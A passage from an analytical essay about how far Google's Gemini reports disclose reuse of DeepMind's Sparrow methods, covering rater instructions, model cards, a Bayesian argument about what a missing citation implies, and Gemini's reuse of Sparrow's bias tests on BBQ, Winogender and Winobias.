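The missing points that matter most for Sparrow are who produced Google's human feedback, what instructions they received, and where they worked and what they earned. The instructions would have shown whether Gemini's raters probed one rule at a time, as Sparrow's did. Google said that disclosing such details could help people who wanted to manipulate its training data. Some kinds of information do carry that risk, but DeepMind had published Sparrow's rules and described its raters' tasks in detail only three years earlier.

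Google did disclose some information about synthetic data, but it repeats the wording of *Gemini 2.5*, including the phrase about Constitutional AI. Finding the same few sentences in several places therefore adds no new evidence.

Recent documents give little more help. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026. Each card briefly summarises what a model does, how Google tested it and what its limits are. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than before, but some later cards depend on earlier ones. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, for example, refers readers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) for the safety policies and the approach to testing.

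Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer, at over 90 pages, but only about one page covers model training. Most of the report concerns dangers that Sparrow's rules did not cover, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. In its annual update on responsible AI, Google (2026) says it uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make its models follow its content policies, and adds filters outside the model. That description would fit Sparrow's methods, Anthropic's or OpenAI's equally well.

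Documents can also arrive late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' abilities, limits and risks. A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming. Without them, anyone looking for Sparrow's methods in Gemini 2.5 that April would have found nothing, whether or not Google had used those methods.

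A simple calculation shows how little silence proves when a company discloses so little. Suppose that the chance that Google used one of Sparrow's methods was 50% before anyone looked at the documents. Suppose also that Google would mention a method it had used only a quarter of the time, roughly its rate of disclosure on training data, and would never mention one it had not used. After finding no mention, the chance that it used the method is:

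(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

Google's silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. If Google mentioned its methods 80% of the time, the same silence would lower the estimate to 17%.

So the absence of a Sparrow citation means more where Google described its methods in detail. Google described the factuality training at some length and cited GopherCite, and in the revised report it cited Sparrow for the bias tests. It evidently knew the research and was willing to credit it. For the safety training, which it explained in similar detail, it credited Constitutional AI instead. This is modest evidence that Sparrow's rule reward model was not the main influence. Google disclosed almost nothing about the instructions for raters, so the lack of a citation there is little evidence either way.

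### The bias tests

The bias tests are the one part of the Sparrow paper that Google says it reused. In the revised Gemini 1.0 report, Google describes testing Gemini on Winogender, BBQ and a similar set called Winobias, "following the same setup" as the Sparrow paper and using its bias score. Three people who had worked on Sparrow's bias tests, Hendricks, Rauh and Comanescu, were core contributors to Gemini, so they may well have brought the tests with them.

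Gemini's average score on BBQ stayed close to zero, which means no bias in either direction, whereas reinforcement learning had raised Sparrow's to 0.10. Gemini was also a far more capable model, and Google found that accuracy on most of these tests quickly approached 99%. Google took this as a sign that better language models may be less prone to such errors. It also concluded that the tests had become too easy and that researchers needed new ones that go beyond two genders and the most common stereotypes.
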